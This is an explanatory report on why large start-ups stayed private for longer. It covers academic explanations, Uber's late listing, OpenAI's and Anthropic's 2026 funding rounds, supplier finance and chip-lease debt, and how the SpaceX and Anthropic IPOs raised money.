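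Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, were particularly suitable investors for the largest start-ups. A single fund can provide billions of dollars while adding only one name to the shareholder register. It also has no outside investors to repay, whereas a typical venture-capital fund has a fixed life and must eventually sell what it owns. City AM credited sovereign wealth and other large pools of private capital with helping Silicon Valley's most powerful companies stay private for more than a decade.

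Tender offers gave shareholders a way to sell. The company typically agrees a price with one or more large investors and tells its employees and early backers how many shares they may sell. The investors then buy those shares, up to an agreed maximum. This lets the company choose its new shareholders. Canva, an Australian design-software company, has held several such sales for its staff. Federal rules on reselling private shares also loosened, and holders can now generally resell after six months or a year. Venture funds that want to leave early can sell their stakes to other funds.

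These sales only partly replace a stock exchange. Employees must wait for the company to arrange a sale and accept the price it has negotiated, and Columbia Business School noted that many employees and early investors would like easier ways to cash out. In the third quarter of 2025, venture funds had held their current investments for almost six years on average, up from around two years in 2000, according to MSCI's *Private markets holding onto assets for longer* (2026).

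A start-up that excites some investors may raise money more cheaply in private than on the stock market. Doidge and colleagues point out that investors generally can't bet against a private company by selling its shares short. The most optimistic investors can therefore have a large influence on the price. Without this effect, private capital should in theory be more expensive, because fewer investors can provide it, they have to spend more on research, and they can't easily sell.

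### The competing explanations

Private money made it possible to avoid a listing, but economists disagree about how much of the decline it caused.

Gao, Ritter and Zhu argued in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?* (2013) that small companies increasingly do better by selling themselves to a larger one, because the buyer can bring a new product to market faster and spread the cost of making and selling it over a wider range of products. An average of 165 companies a year with sales below $50m went public in 1980–2000, but only 28 a year did in 2001–2012. IPOs by larger companies fell much less, from 145 a year to 71, and the total IPOs raised each year barely changed after inflation.

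Small listed companies had also become less profitable. In every year since 1998, more than 60% of the small companies that had listed in the previous three years were losing money, a level never reached between 1980 and 1997. Gao and colleagues found that IPO numbers had gradually declined, as their theory predicted, and that the 2002 regulations had no clear additional effect.

This explanation fits small companies better than giants. Hardly anyone could afford to buy OpenAI, although some very valuable start-ups do find a buyer. Cursor, a young AI coding company, was nearing a valuation of $50bn before SpaceX bought it, according to Ankura's *The New IPO Playbook*. And if start-ups were mainly selling themselves to larger companies, there should be fewer old, independent, private ones, but the NBER figures show that their share more than doubled.

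In 2017, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz estimated how many listed companies each country should have, given its income per person and how well its laws protect shareholders from self-dealing by insiders. A country's shortfall from that estimate is its "listing gap". In the 2025 update, the American gap was 5,420 companies in 2012 and 7,162 in 2023. Other developed countries had more listed companies per person in 2023 than in 1996, so a worldwide change in technology can't easily explain why the United States lost so many.

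The size of the gap is less convincing than its existence. A gap of 7,162 companies implies that the United States should have had about 11,500 listed companies in 2023, far more than at its peak in 1996. The gap also doesn't show why the companies are missing. Doidge and colleagues consider several possible causes, including weak competition enforcement and more readily available private capital. Mergers directly account for much of the decline, since two listed companies that merge become one.

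A more popular explanation is the cost of being public, especially since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on accounting and governance. But the gap opened in 1999 and the number of IPOs fell from 380 in 2000 to 80 in 2001, too early for the Act to have caused either. The cost is still real, and *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates it from rules that apply only to companies whose publicly held shares are worth more than a certain amount. If unusually many companies stay just below the threshold, for example by borrowing instead of selling shares, what they give up to do so indicates roughly how expensive the rule is.

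By this method, the rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value. But according to a summary by Columbia Business School, the rules explain only about 7.3% of the decline in IPOs. They probably explain even less of why the largest start-ups stayed private, because many of the costs are fixed and hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Founders of such companies have more reason to worry about losing control. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that founders who kept a larger share of their company were less likely to take it public or sell it. Founders of better companies tend to keep larger shares, and better companies are also more likely to go public. To separate the effect of ownership from that of quality, the researchers looked at founders who had started raising money when state pension funds had plenty to invest locally. Those founders got better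 terms for reasons unrelated to the quality of their companies, and seven years later their companies were less likely to have gone public or been sold.

Venture investors usually want a listing or a sale because they need to return money to their own backers. When private capital became abundant, it paid for growth and also gave founders more bargaining power with these investors. Of the explanations for why the very largest start-ups stayed private, this is the most convincing. A founder who dislikes public scrutiny can avoid it for as long as private investors keep funding the company.

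### Uber's late listing

Uber grew this way despite losing money. It raised some $20bn from investors in the decade before its IPO in May 2019, according to DW, and had lost about $9bn by then. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund was among its backers. In early 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank bought new shares at $48.77 each and, in a large secondary sale, existing ones at a much lower price, Firstpost (2019) reported. The secondary sale let earlier shareholders cash out at a discount more than a year before the listing.

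Private investors valued Uber at $76bn in August 2018, and later that year bankers were imagining an IPO at $120bn, according to Xconomy's *Uber Completes $8.1B Public Market Debut in Spite of Tumultuous Past*. The IPO instead valued Uber at $82bn and raised $8.1bn from the sale of 180m shares at $45 each. That price was more than $3 below the last private round's, according to Renaissance Capital (2019), an IPO research firm. The total valuation was still higher than in August 2018, partly because it covered more shares.

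The shares fell again on the first day of trading. Buyers in the IPO lost $618m on paper, about $3.40 a share, which Fortune (2019) called the worst dollar loss for an American IPO in records going back to 1975. The whole market fell that day because of the trade war with China, but the IPO price was already below the final private price before trading began. Uber had also raised two and a half times as much privately as it did in the IPO. This fits the idea that optimistic private investors can make staying private cheaper, at least until those investors need to sell their shares.

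Uber also had some control over its losses. Much of its investors' money went towards selling rides below cost, while the drivers provided their own cars. If money had become scarce, Uber could have raised its prices and accepted slower growth.

### Where AI developers differ

An AI developer with large take-or-pay commitments has much less freedom to slow down, and raising its prices could drive customers to a rival and make the problem worse.

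AI developers also need far more money than earlier start-ups did. Doidge and colleagues note that venture capital historically went to companies with limited capital needs and investments that paid off quickly. Uber's $20bn was extraordinary by that standard, but OpenAI was expecting to burn almost six times as much before it became profitable. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months after September 2026 were $70.7bn, more than double what all the older venture-backed start-ups in the United States raised privately in 2015. Private investors have become willing to invest much more since then, as OpenAI's latest rounds show, but an AI developer needs them to keep investing at that level for years.

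Canva and Databricks, a data-software company, had more freedom than the AI developers to choose when to list, according to City AM. Databricks had annualised revenue of more than $4bn and told investors that it was generating cash. Both companies had recurring revenue, manageable capital needs and business models that investors already understood. Anthropic was growing much faster than either, but its usage-based revenue was harder to predict years ahead.

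In other respects, the AI developers were well placed to remain private. Rule 506 doesn't limit how much a company can raise, staff who are given shares don't count towards the 2012 limit on shareholders, and investors were offering very high valuations. The law had helped push Google onto the stock market, but it did not force the AI developers to follow.

Renewed interest in IPOs also had causes other than AI. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Sees End of Startups' 'Private-for-Longer' Mantra* (2025) reported that, in October 2025, the bank's co-head of technology investment banking said start-ups that had been asking for help to stay private were beginning to think about listing, probably in 2027 or 2028. Bankers earn fees from IPOs, so the remark is partly a sales pitch.

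Anthropic hardly fits the trend towards staying private for longer. SpaceX listed at 24, twice the median age of the companies that went public in 2025, but Anthropic was only five. Five was the median age of companies that went public in 1999, when a fast-growing company with heavy losses would normally have raised its next round of funding on the stock market.

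## How much private investors, suppliers and lenders could provide

In December 2025 The Economist expected private money to stop keeping up with what AI developers wanted to spend. Over the next five months, Anthropic and OpenAI raised $217bn in three private rounds, about seven times what Saudi Aramco raised in 2019 in the largest IPO up to then. Close to half of that came from companies that sell the two developers chips and computing. The rounds therefore show that the developers could raise very large sums privately, but they are weaker evidence of how much could come from the venture funds and pension funds that The Economist had in mind.

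### Why private money might run short

Venture-capital and private-equity funds get most of their money from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. A pension fund with $100bn might decide to keep up to 10% of it, or $10bn, in such funds. When one of them sells a start-up or takes it public, the pension fund gets cash back and can put it into the next fund. If the start-ups stay private, it gets no cash back, and rising valuations make the shortage worse because the $10bn stake may grow to $13bn on paper and exceed the 10% limit.

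Private assets stopped growing at just over $20trn, while institutions demanded payouts before they committed more money. SpaceX and the other very large companies had added to the problem by staying private, since their investors couldn't easily get their money out.

Although the total was flat, funds could still reinvest what they got back from old investments, and many chose AI over everything else. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took more than 80% of American venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega-IPOs From Companies Like SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic*. Even if those five had taken all of it, they would have raised at most a quarter more.

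The $130trn value of listed shares is also a poor guide to how much public investors would pay for new ones. Cambridge Associates cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of about $600bn for all share sales in 2026, including IPOs. The three private rounds came to more than a third of that. Public markets may well have had more new cash to offer, but these figures don't support an advantage anywhere near the six-to-one ratio of the totals.

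### Who paid for the three rounds

OpenAI's private rounds had been growing quickly. It raised $6.6bn in October 2024 and $40bn in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The round that closed on 31 March 2026 raised $122bn.

The companies named their investors but mostly did not say how much each one invested. The table combines the announcements from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) with the sums reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

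| Round | Valuation | Total | Cloud companies and Nvidia | SoftBank | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380bn | $30bn | Up to $15bn | – | At least $15bn |
| OpenAI, February–March | $852bn | $122bn | $80bn | $30bn | $12bn |
| Anthropic, May | $965bn | $65bn | $15bn | – | $50bn |

The last column is slightly higher than the amount from ordinary investors, because it includes undisclosed amounts from Microsoft in OpenAI's round and from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix in Anthropic's May round.

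Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided 90% of the money OpenAI raised. Amazon and Nvidia sell it computing and chips, and SoftBank is a partner in its data centres. Of the other $12bn, more than $3bn came from individuals who invested through their banks. The many venture funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds that backed OpenAI therefore put in less than $9bn between them. This strongly supports The Economist's claim that such funds were reaching their limits, although it's also possible that OpenAI preferred partners who could supply computing.

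Anthropic, by contrast, raised large sums from investors who weren't selling it anything. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led its February round, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's Temasek also took part. According to Anthropic (2026), four American investment firms led a $65bn round in May, and only $15bn of it came from the big cloud companies. Close to $50bn therefore came from investors who weren't suppliers.

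They also paid a higher price. Anthropic sold 7.9% of itself for $30bn in February and 6.7% for $65bn in May. If investors had been running out of money, they would probably have demanded a larger share for each dollar. The May valuation is less extravagant than it looks, because Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14bn to $47bn since February. Investors paid about 21 times annualised revenue in May, down from 27 times in February.

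### How much of OpenAI's money was conditional

OpenAI described the $122bn as "committed capital", some of which investors would pay later. Amazon paid $15bn at the start and promised to pay the other $35bn later. SoftBank and Nvidia planned to pay their $30bn each in three instalments over the year, according to The Standard, which cited a report from when the companies were still negotiating. If the instalments were equal and the remaining investors paid in full, OpenAI had received about $47bn by the end of March.

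Even $47bn would have lasted OpenAI more than three years at its projected 2026 rate of cash burn, which *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) put at about $14bn for the year. The company expected to burn far more in later years, but it did not need all the money at once.

Amazon's $35bn is the most interesting part, because it seemed to give OpenAI a direct financial reason to list. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported in February that the money might depend on an IPO or on OpenAI reaching artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI on a par with human abilities. Amazon's filings with the SEC, which GeekWire examined, partly confirmed this. Amazon could buy its remaining shares whenever it liked, but two events would oblige it to buy them all:

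- **An undisclosed milestone.** Amazon would have five business days to pay. The filing blacks out the definition, and Altman suggested that it wasn't general intelligence.
- **An IPO.** OpenAI could notify Amazon once it had filed confidentially. Amazon would then have to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public prospectus, whichever came later.

The obligation would lapse if neither happened by the end of 2028, or if the two companies ended their agreement to develop products together.

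Amazon had paid the remaining $35bn by the end of July 2026, though OpenAI had not gone public. It invested $13.7bn in the second quarter and the last $21.3bn after 30 June, and it didn't explain why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI's confidential filing in June can't have forced the payment by itself, because the deadline also depended on a public prospectus. The two events don't explain a partial payment either, because each required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. Most likely Amazon chose to pay early or the companies changed the terms. Either way, OpenAI received money that had seemed to depend on its going public, so it lost a strong financial reason to list quickly.

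### How long private investors could continue

In April, days after OpenAI's round closed, Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) argued that neither company needed to go public immediately. Both had plenty of cash for chips and could raise more from private investors, particularly Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. Employees who wanted to sell shares could also find private buyers. The companies could afford acquisitions too. Anthropic had reportedly just paid about $400m for Coefficient Bio, which develops AI for biological research, and OpenAI had bought a technology talk show for a reported sum in the low hundreds of millions.

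On this view, the companies' reason to list was that both expected to be worth trillions of dollars. Axios wrote that private money was deep but "not bottomless", though it didn't estimate the limit. Anthropic's $65bn round followed less than two months later, so private investors could provide much more than the $30bn it had raised in February.

The overlap between the investor lists gives a better idea of the constraint. At least 11 firms took part in all three rounds: Altimeter, Blackstone, Coatue, D1 Capital, D. E. Shaw, Dragoneer, Fidelity, Insight Partners, MGX, Sequoia and Temasek. Each invested in two direct competitors within about four months. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) likewise described overlapping groups of sovereign wealth funds and institutions behind OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

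In May, Anthropic named about 30 investors other than the cloud companies. If they provided the whole $50bn, they paid an average of more than $1.6bn each for shares that they couldn't easily resell. Investments of that size made The Economist's worry about concentration more convincing than its worry about the total, because a fund can believe that Anthropic is an excellent investment and still decide that it already owns enough of it.

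OpenAI tried to reach individual investors by selling shares through banks and arranging for several ARK Invest funds, which anyone can buy on a stock exchange, to include its shares. Individuals provided $3bn, only about 2.5% of the round. Private companies can reach some ordinary savers, but they haven't yet raised nearly as much from them as the largest IPOs raise from the public.

These amounts still look large beside what the developers needed. OpenAI's spring round covered its whole forecast cash burn. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would need about $128bn by the end of 2030, or about two more rounds the size of the one in May. But those rounds would be hard to sell then. Private money was most plentiful for Anthropic when it was growing fastest, and investors' willingness to pay could fall just as its need for cash rose.

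OpenAI had to cut the target for its autumn round, which suggests that access to private money can change quickly. This is the clearest sign of a limit in 2026, but it could reflect doubts about OpenAI as easily as a shortage of private money. In February, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted Angelo Bochanis of Renaissance Capital as saying that private markets had been "throwing dozens of billions of dollars at these companies", though he thought the first to list could raise even more.

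### How suppliers finance their customers

Amazon's deal with OpenAI shows how a supplier can pay for part of its own sales. Amazon announced the investment and a larger cloud contract together in February 2026. The money moves in four steps:

1. Amazon pays OpenAI $50bn and receives shares.
2. OpenAI agrees to buy another $100bn of computing from Amazon over eight years, on top of an existing $38bn contract. This includes about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
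3. Amazon builds the capacity, and OpenAI pays for it over the life of the contract. Amazon records these payments as revenue.
4. Amazon keeps the shares. If OpenAI succeeds, it profits from both the shares and the sales.

Over the eight years, OpenAI pays Amazon $100bn for computing, but Amazon invests half that amount in OpenAI beforehand. The result is much the same as if OpenAI had paid $50bn in cash and $50bn in its own shares.

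Other deals have a similar structure, though the supplier usually covers less of the bill. O'Brien reported that Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest $15bn in Anthropic, and that in the same deal Anthropic committed to buy some $30bn of computing from Microsoft. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, describes an April 2026 agreement in which Amazon invested $5bn at once and promised up to $20bn more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

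In the best-known example, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100bn in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested about $10bn and, by Jensen Huang's estimate, made about $35bn in sales. The deal never got beyond the letter of intent in its original form, and Nvidia contributed only $30bn to OpenAI's 2026 round.

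| Deal | Investment | Purchases | Investment per dollar of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50bn | $100bn | 50 cents |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic | $15bn | About $30bn | 50 cents |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $25bn | Over $100bn | Up to 25 cents |
| Nvidia and OpenAI (letter of intent) | Up to $100bn | About $350bn | Up to 29 cents |

A developer has to find the other 50 to 75 cents elsewhere. Supplier finance therefore brings in money early but can also increase the amount a developer eventually needs from customers or other investors. The size of the increase depends on whether the developer would have bought the computing anyway. Anthropic probably would have bought most of it, because it was turning customers away for lack of capacity.

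Critics call these arrangements circular because the same money can appear as an investment in one company and as revenue at another. A supplier's sales can then look like independent demand when the supplier has partly paid for them. The arrangements also expose a supplier to several losses at once. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and the value of its OpenAI shares, and would have to find other customers for its data centres.

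Rising valuations can also make suppliers look more profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $27.5bn of operating income and $53.4bn of pre-tax non-operating income, which came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon made this gain on Anthropic by revaluing its shares, rather than selling them, after other investors agreed to pay a higher price for Anthropic's shares.

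The accusation is fair about OpenAI's round, where suppliers provided two-thirds of the money. It is less persuasive about Anthropic's finances by late 2026. Supplier money had helped Anthropic grow, and in 2025 customers outside the circle didn't pay it enough to cover its computing. By the third quarter of 2026 they did, and Anthropic's computing costs were well below its revenue.

Suppliers can't invest without limit either. Amazon's operations generated $161.4bn of cash in the 12 months to June 2026, nearly $40bn less than its $200bn capital spending plan for the year, even before any investment in OpenAI or Anthropic. Competition law is another constraint. In the second quarter Amazon bought $10bn of non-voting Anthropic shares. According to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), such shares have historically kept similar deals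 out of formal merger reviews, though regulators have still taken an interest.

### Why lenders want shareholders' money beneath them

A lender gets back at most its money plus interest, however valuable the borrower becomes, so it cares mostly about what happens when things go badly. A company that loses money can't pay interest out of profits, so it has to use cash raised from shareholders.

Suppose a company buys $10bn of chips with $8bn from lenders and $2bn from shareholders, and then goes bankrupt. If the chips sell for $8.5bn, the lenders get all their money back and the shareholders lose $1.5bn. If the chips sell for $7bn, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $1bn. The shareholders' $2bn protects the lenders against the first $2bn of losses. Lenders want more of this protection when the value of the chips is less certain.

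For this reason, debt can't simply replace the money from share sales. In March 2026, OpenAI's main credit line, which works like an overdraft, was about $4.7bn, less than 4% of the funding round it had just closed. OpenAI hadn't used any of the credit line.

A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, often at a discount to the price in the next funding round. If an investor lends $1bn with a 20% discount and the next round's price is $100 a share, the investor gets 12.5m shares at $80 each, worth $1.25bn. Amazon first invested in Anthropic this way in 2023. The notes let a young company raise money before anyone has agreed what it is worth. Buyers are usually hoping for shares, so sales of these notes are weak evidence of how far ordinary lenders trust an AI developer.

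### The $35bn chip lease

Lenders are more willing to finance chips if somebody else guarantees the loan. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a deal worth about $35bn to provide Anthropic with Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Broadcom helps make. Apollo called it the largest private financing ever, according to Quartz (2026).

An Apollo business set up a separate company just for this deal. The company borrowed money, raised some more from shareholders, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. It uses Anthropic's rent to repay the lenders. Communications Today noted that the lenders are also protected by the long-term value of the chips, which nobody knows. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) says the loan doesn't appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. But Anthropic still owes the rent, which is probably included in its $161.2bn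 of Broadcom-related leases.

The debt came in three layers:

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | One percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom has to pay the holders of the A1 and A2 notes whatever they are still owed. The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reported that Broadcom's support made borrowing much cheaper. On the A2 notes alone, the difference between 5.75% and 8.5% comes to $660m a year. Part of that difference is due to the B notes ranking behind the others, which would make them riskier even without Broadcom's support.

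Broadcom, an established and profitable company, guarantees $30bn of the $34.5bn, or 87%, so those lenders are mostly trusting Broadcom. Only the buyers of the $4.5bn of B notes depend entirely on Anthropic and its chips. The deal is therefore good evidence that lenders had plenty of money for AI, but not that they would lend it to a developer on its own.

It is another form of supplier finance. Broadcom profits from making the chips and helps sell them by promising to repay most of the loan that pays for them. If AI demand collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just as the chips' resale value fell, and Broadcom would have to make up the difference while losing orders.

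### The Bank of England's warning

Much of the borrowing for AI is done by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre networks, rather than by the developers themselves. In its Financial Stability Report of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026 to over $305bn. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government.

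The Bank of England's report also gives a larger figure, just over $4trn, for the hyperscalers' potential exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This total adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to the companies' existing debt. It is not a forecast of losses, and many of those commitments will pay for data centres that earn money. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists SpaceX among the six hyperscalers, alongside Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

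The Bank's main concern was that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread. For example, Amazon was spending more than its operations brought in, so its ability to invest in OpenAI depended partly on the bond market. If bond investors demanded higher interest, Amazon might invest less, and OpenAI would have to look elsewhere for money even if nothing had changed in its own business.

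Lenders were lending more than ever at the time of the Bank's warning, so the warning doesn't show that they had run out of money. The Bank expected the industry to need still more in 2027, from both lenders and shareholders, and suggested that the borrowing might already be large enough to push up interest rates around the world. Private finance for AI seems more likely to become expensive gradually than to run out suddenly. A company that expects this has a reason to sell shares while investors are still keen.

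### The Chinese developers that listed first

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, went public in Hong Kong in early January 2026, months ahead of the American companies. Each raised roughly $600m. Anthropic raised 50 times as much from private investors the following month, so the overall size of private markets can't be why the two Chinese companies listed.

Zhipu and MiniMax may well have outgrown the private money available to them. Since January 2025, American rules have restricted investment in Chinese AI developers, which cut the two companies off from many of the funds that backed OpenAI and Anthropic. Hong Kong had also made it easier in 2023 for young technology companies with little revenue to list, so the timing of the listings doesn't prove that private money was short. But $600m was modest by the standards of American private rounds, and a company with easy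 access to those investors would have had little need to raise it on the stock market.

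## How the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings raised money

SpaceX raised about $86bn by selling shares to the public in June 2026. In November Anthropic raised $92bn the same way, plus $26bn from seven chip and cloud companies. These were the two largest IPOs ever, but neither company raised as much as OpenAI had in its $122bn private round that spring.

The IPOs attracted different buyers. Only $12bn of OpenAI's round came from investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Anthropic raised more than seven times that amount from the funds and individuals who bought shares in its IPO.

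### From a draft prospectus to the first trade

An American IPO usually has eight steps:

1. The company sends the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus, and the SEC's staff ask for changes. Rivals can't read the draft, and the company can still back out quietly. Anthropic spent almost five months on this step.
2. The company publishes the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out on 26 October, and the presentations began exactly 15 days later.
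3. Executives present the company to fund managers, usually for a week or two. This is the roadshow.
4. The banks that run the sale, called underwriters, ask investors how many shares they want and at what price. They collect the answers in an order book.
5. On the evening before trading starts, the company and its banks set the price and divide the shares among the investors.
6. The shares start trading. The company receives the price it set the evening before, however high the shares go.
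7. Employees and earlier investors usually have to wait before they can sell, often for about six months. This is the lock-up.
8. The company can later sell more shares, or borrow by selling bonds.

Suppose a company wants to sell 100 shares. Its order book shows that investors would buy 60 at $12, 130 at $11 or 250 at $10. It can't sell them all at $12. It could sell them at $11 and raise $1,100, but many companies would choose $10. That raises only $100 less, and the investors who didn't get enough shares will probably push the price up on the first day.

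The underwriters usually sell 15% more shares than the company has agreed to issue, so in this example they sell 115. If the price then rises, they buy the extra 15 from the company at the IPO price, and the company raises more money. If the price falls, they buy the 15 on the stock exchange instead, which helps support the price. Bankers call the option to buy the extra shares from the company a greenshoe, after the first company to use it.

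The share price rose in both the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings in 2026, and the banks exercised their full option to buy extra shares. This made the final totals 15% higher than the $75bn and $81.3bn reported in most headlines.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investor presentations began | 4 June | 10 November |
| Pricing | 11 June | 18 November |
| First trade | 12 June | 19 November |
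| IPO price | $135 | $83 |
| Basic offer | 555.6m shares, $75.0bn | 980m shares, $81.3bn |
| With the extra shares | 638.9m shares, $86.3bn | 1,127m shares, $93.5bn |
| Close on the first day | About $161 (up 19%) | $97.17 (up 17%) |

*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of $85.7bn, but this is probably the amount left after fees. It is slightly less than the number of shares multiplied by the price, and SpaceX's prospectus had given the same figure as the proceeds after fees. Fees and expenses were only about $0.6bn.

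### How xAI reached the market inside SpaceX

xAI went public without selling any shares of its own. SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026 and paid entirely in SpaceX shares, which xAI's investors could expect to trade on a stock exchange once SpaceX listed. The merger itself brought in no cash. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as if they had already been one business, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

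This was probably a much easier route than a separate listing. Tunguz (2026) broke down SpaceX's 2025 results from its prospectus. The AI division includes the social network X.

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $11.4bn | $4.4bn profit | $4.2bn |
| Rockets and launches | $4.1bn | $0.7bn loss | $3.8bn |
| AI | $3.2bn | $6.4bn loss | $12.7bn |

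Had it not been part of SpaceX, which had a profitable satellite business, xAI would have had to sell shares in a company that lost $2 for every $1 of revenue.

Starlink's profits covered about two-thirds of the AI division's operating loss and left nothing for its data centres. SpaceX as a whole earned $6.6bn before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, but its capital expenditure was $20.7bn. It had to cover most of the difference with savings, borrowing or new shares.

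Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) reported that SpaceX had $29.1bn of debt and that its cash fell from $24.75bn to $15.85bn in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the cash would have run out in less than six months. SpaceX clearly needed more money, though it could have borrowed more or held another private round instead of going public.

SpaceX said it would use the IPO proceeds to expand its AI computing, improve its rockets and launch sites, and add satellites, with anything left over for general purposes. AI came first in the list, but the prospectus summary gave no amounts. It also didn't mention repaying debt, although SpaceX reportedly had to use part of the proceeds to repay a $20bn bridge loan.

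A bridge loan is a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term money. SpaceX had reportedly used this one to pay off xAI's older debts. The loan was larger than SpaceX's cash balance at the end of March, so having to repay it soon would have been a strong reason to raise money. It would also mean almost a quarter of the proceeds went to old debts instead of new data centres.

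The rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit of $3.7bn in 2025 and invested $8bn. Without the AI division, SpaceX might still have wanted outside money for Starship, but it probably would not have needed $86bn.

### What Anthropic sold and who bought it

SpaceX announced a fixed price of $135 before the roadshow instead of using a price range. Quartz (2026) described this as a departure from the method most American companies use. SpaceX could still gauge demand from the order book, but the orders didn't change the price.

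Anthropic's price did respond to demand. On 10 November it offered 825m shares at $70–78 each. Eight days later it sold 980m at $83 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). All the added shares were newly issued. The larger sale and higher price brought Anthropic about $20bn more than the original offer would have raised at the middle of its range, before counting the greenshoe. That was as much as OpenAI hoped to raise in its whole autumn round after cutting its target.

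Some investors thought the price was too high. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British investment firm Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek it was "too rich for our tastes". But relative to Anthropic's revenue, the price was close to what private investors had paid in May, about 21 times annualised revenue. The reported $1.5trn IPO valuation was about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, and revenue had probably grown further by November. The stock market provided considerably more money at a similar multiple of revenue.

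Anthropic (2026) reported where the money went when the sale closed on 20 November:

- Anthropic received $91.6bn from the IPO, before fees.
- Existing shareholders who sold some of their shares received about $2bn.
- Anthropic received another $26.0bn from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a business of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They bought non-voting shares at the IPO price in a separate private sale.

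Almost 98% of the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company, and SpaceX sold only new shares in its IPO. If the main purpose had been to let insiders cash out immediately, the companies would have let them sell far more. Insiders may sell much more after the lock-up, and some presumably intended to.

Anthropic still used supplier finance when it went public. Through the private sale, the seven companies provided 22% of the $117.6bn it received, compared with the 23% that cloud companies had provided of its private round in May. Anthropic raised much more in the IPO but remained about as dependent on its suppliers as investors.

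Individual investors had a larger role than in the private rounds. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). If they bought the full 20% of the basic offer, they paid about $16bn, more than five times what OpenAI raised from individuals in the spring.

SpaceX looked for small investors abroad. It held public offers in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and Britain at the same time as the American one. No company had done this before, according to *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026) by Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the deal. The European Union offer covered up to 55.6m shares, a tenth of the basic sale.

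Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the IPO price, and closed at $97.17, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported. If each company had sold its new IPO shares at the first-day closing price, Anthropic would have raised about $16bn more and SpaceX about $17bn more. Much of this was a real cost of going public, but neither company could have avoided all of it, because nobody knew the closing price in advance and a higher IPO price would have put off some buyers.

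### The forecast that the market would run out of room

Tunguz (2026) forecast that the three listings would match a decade of American IPOs, assuming valuations of $1.5trn for SpaceX, $1trn for OpenAI and $380bn for Anthropic. Selling 15% of each would raise $432bn, compared with the $469bn raised by all American IPOs from 2016 to 2025.

Tunguz himself thought IPOs of the usual size were impossible and expected the companies to sell only about 3–8% of their shares.

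He was right about both companies that listed. SpaceX had 13.08bn shares after its basic offer, so the 555.6m it sold were 4.2% of the company. With the greenshoe, it sold 4.9%.

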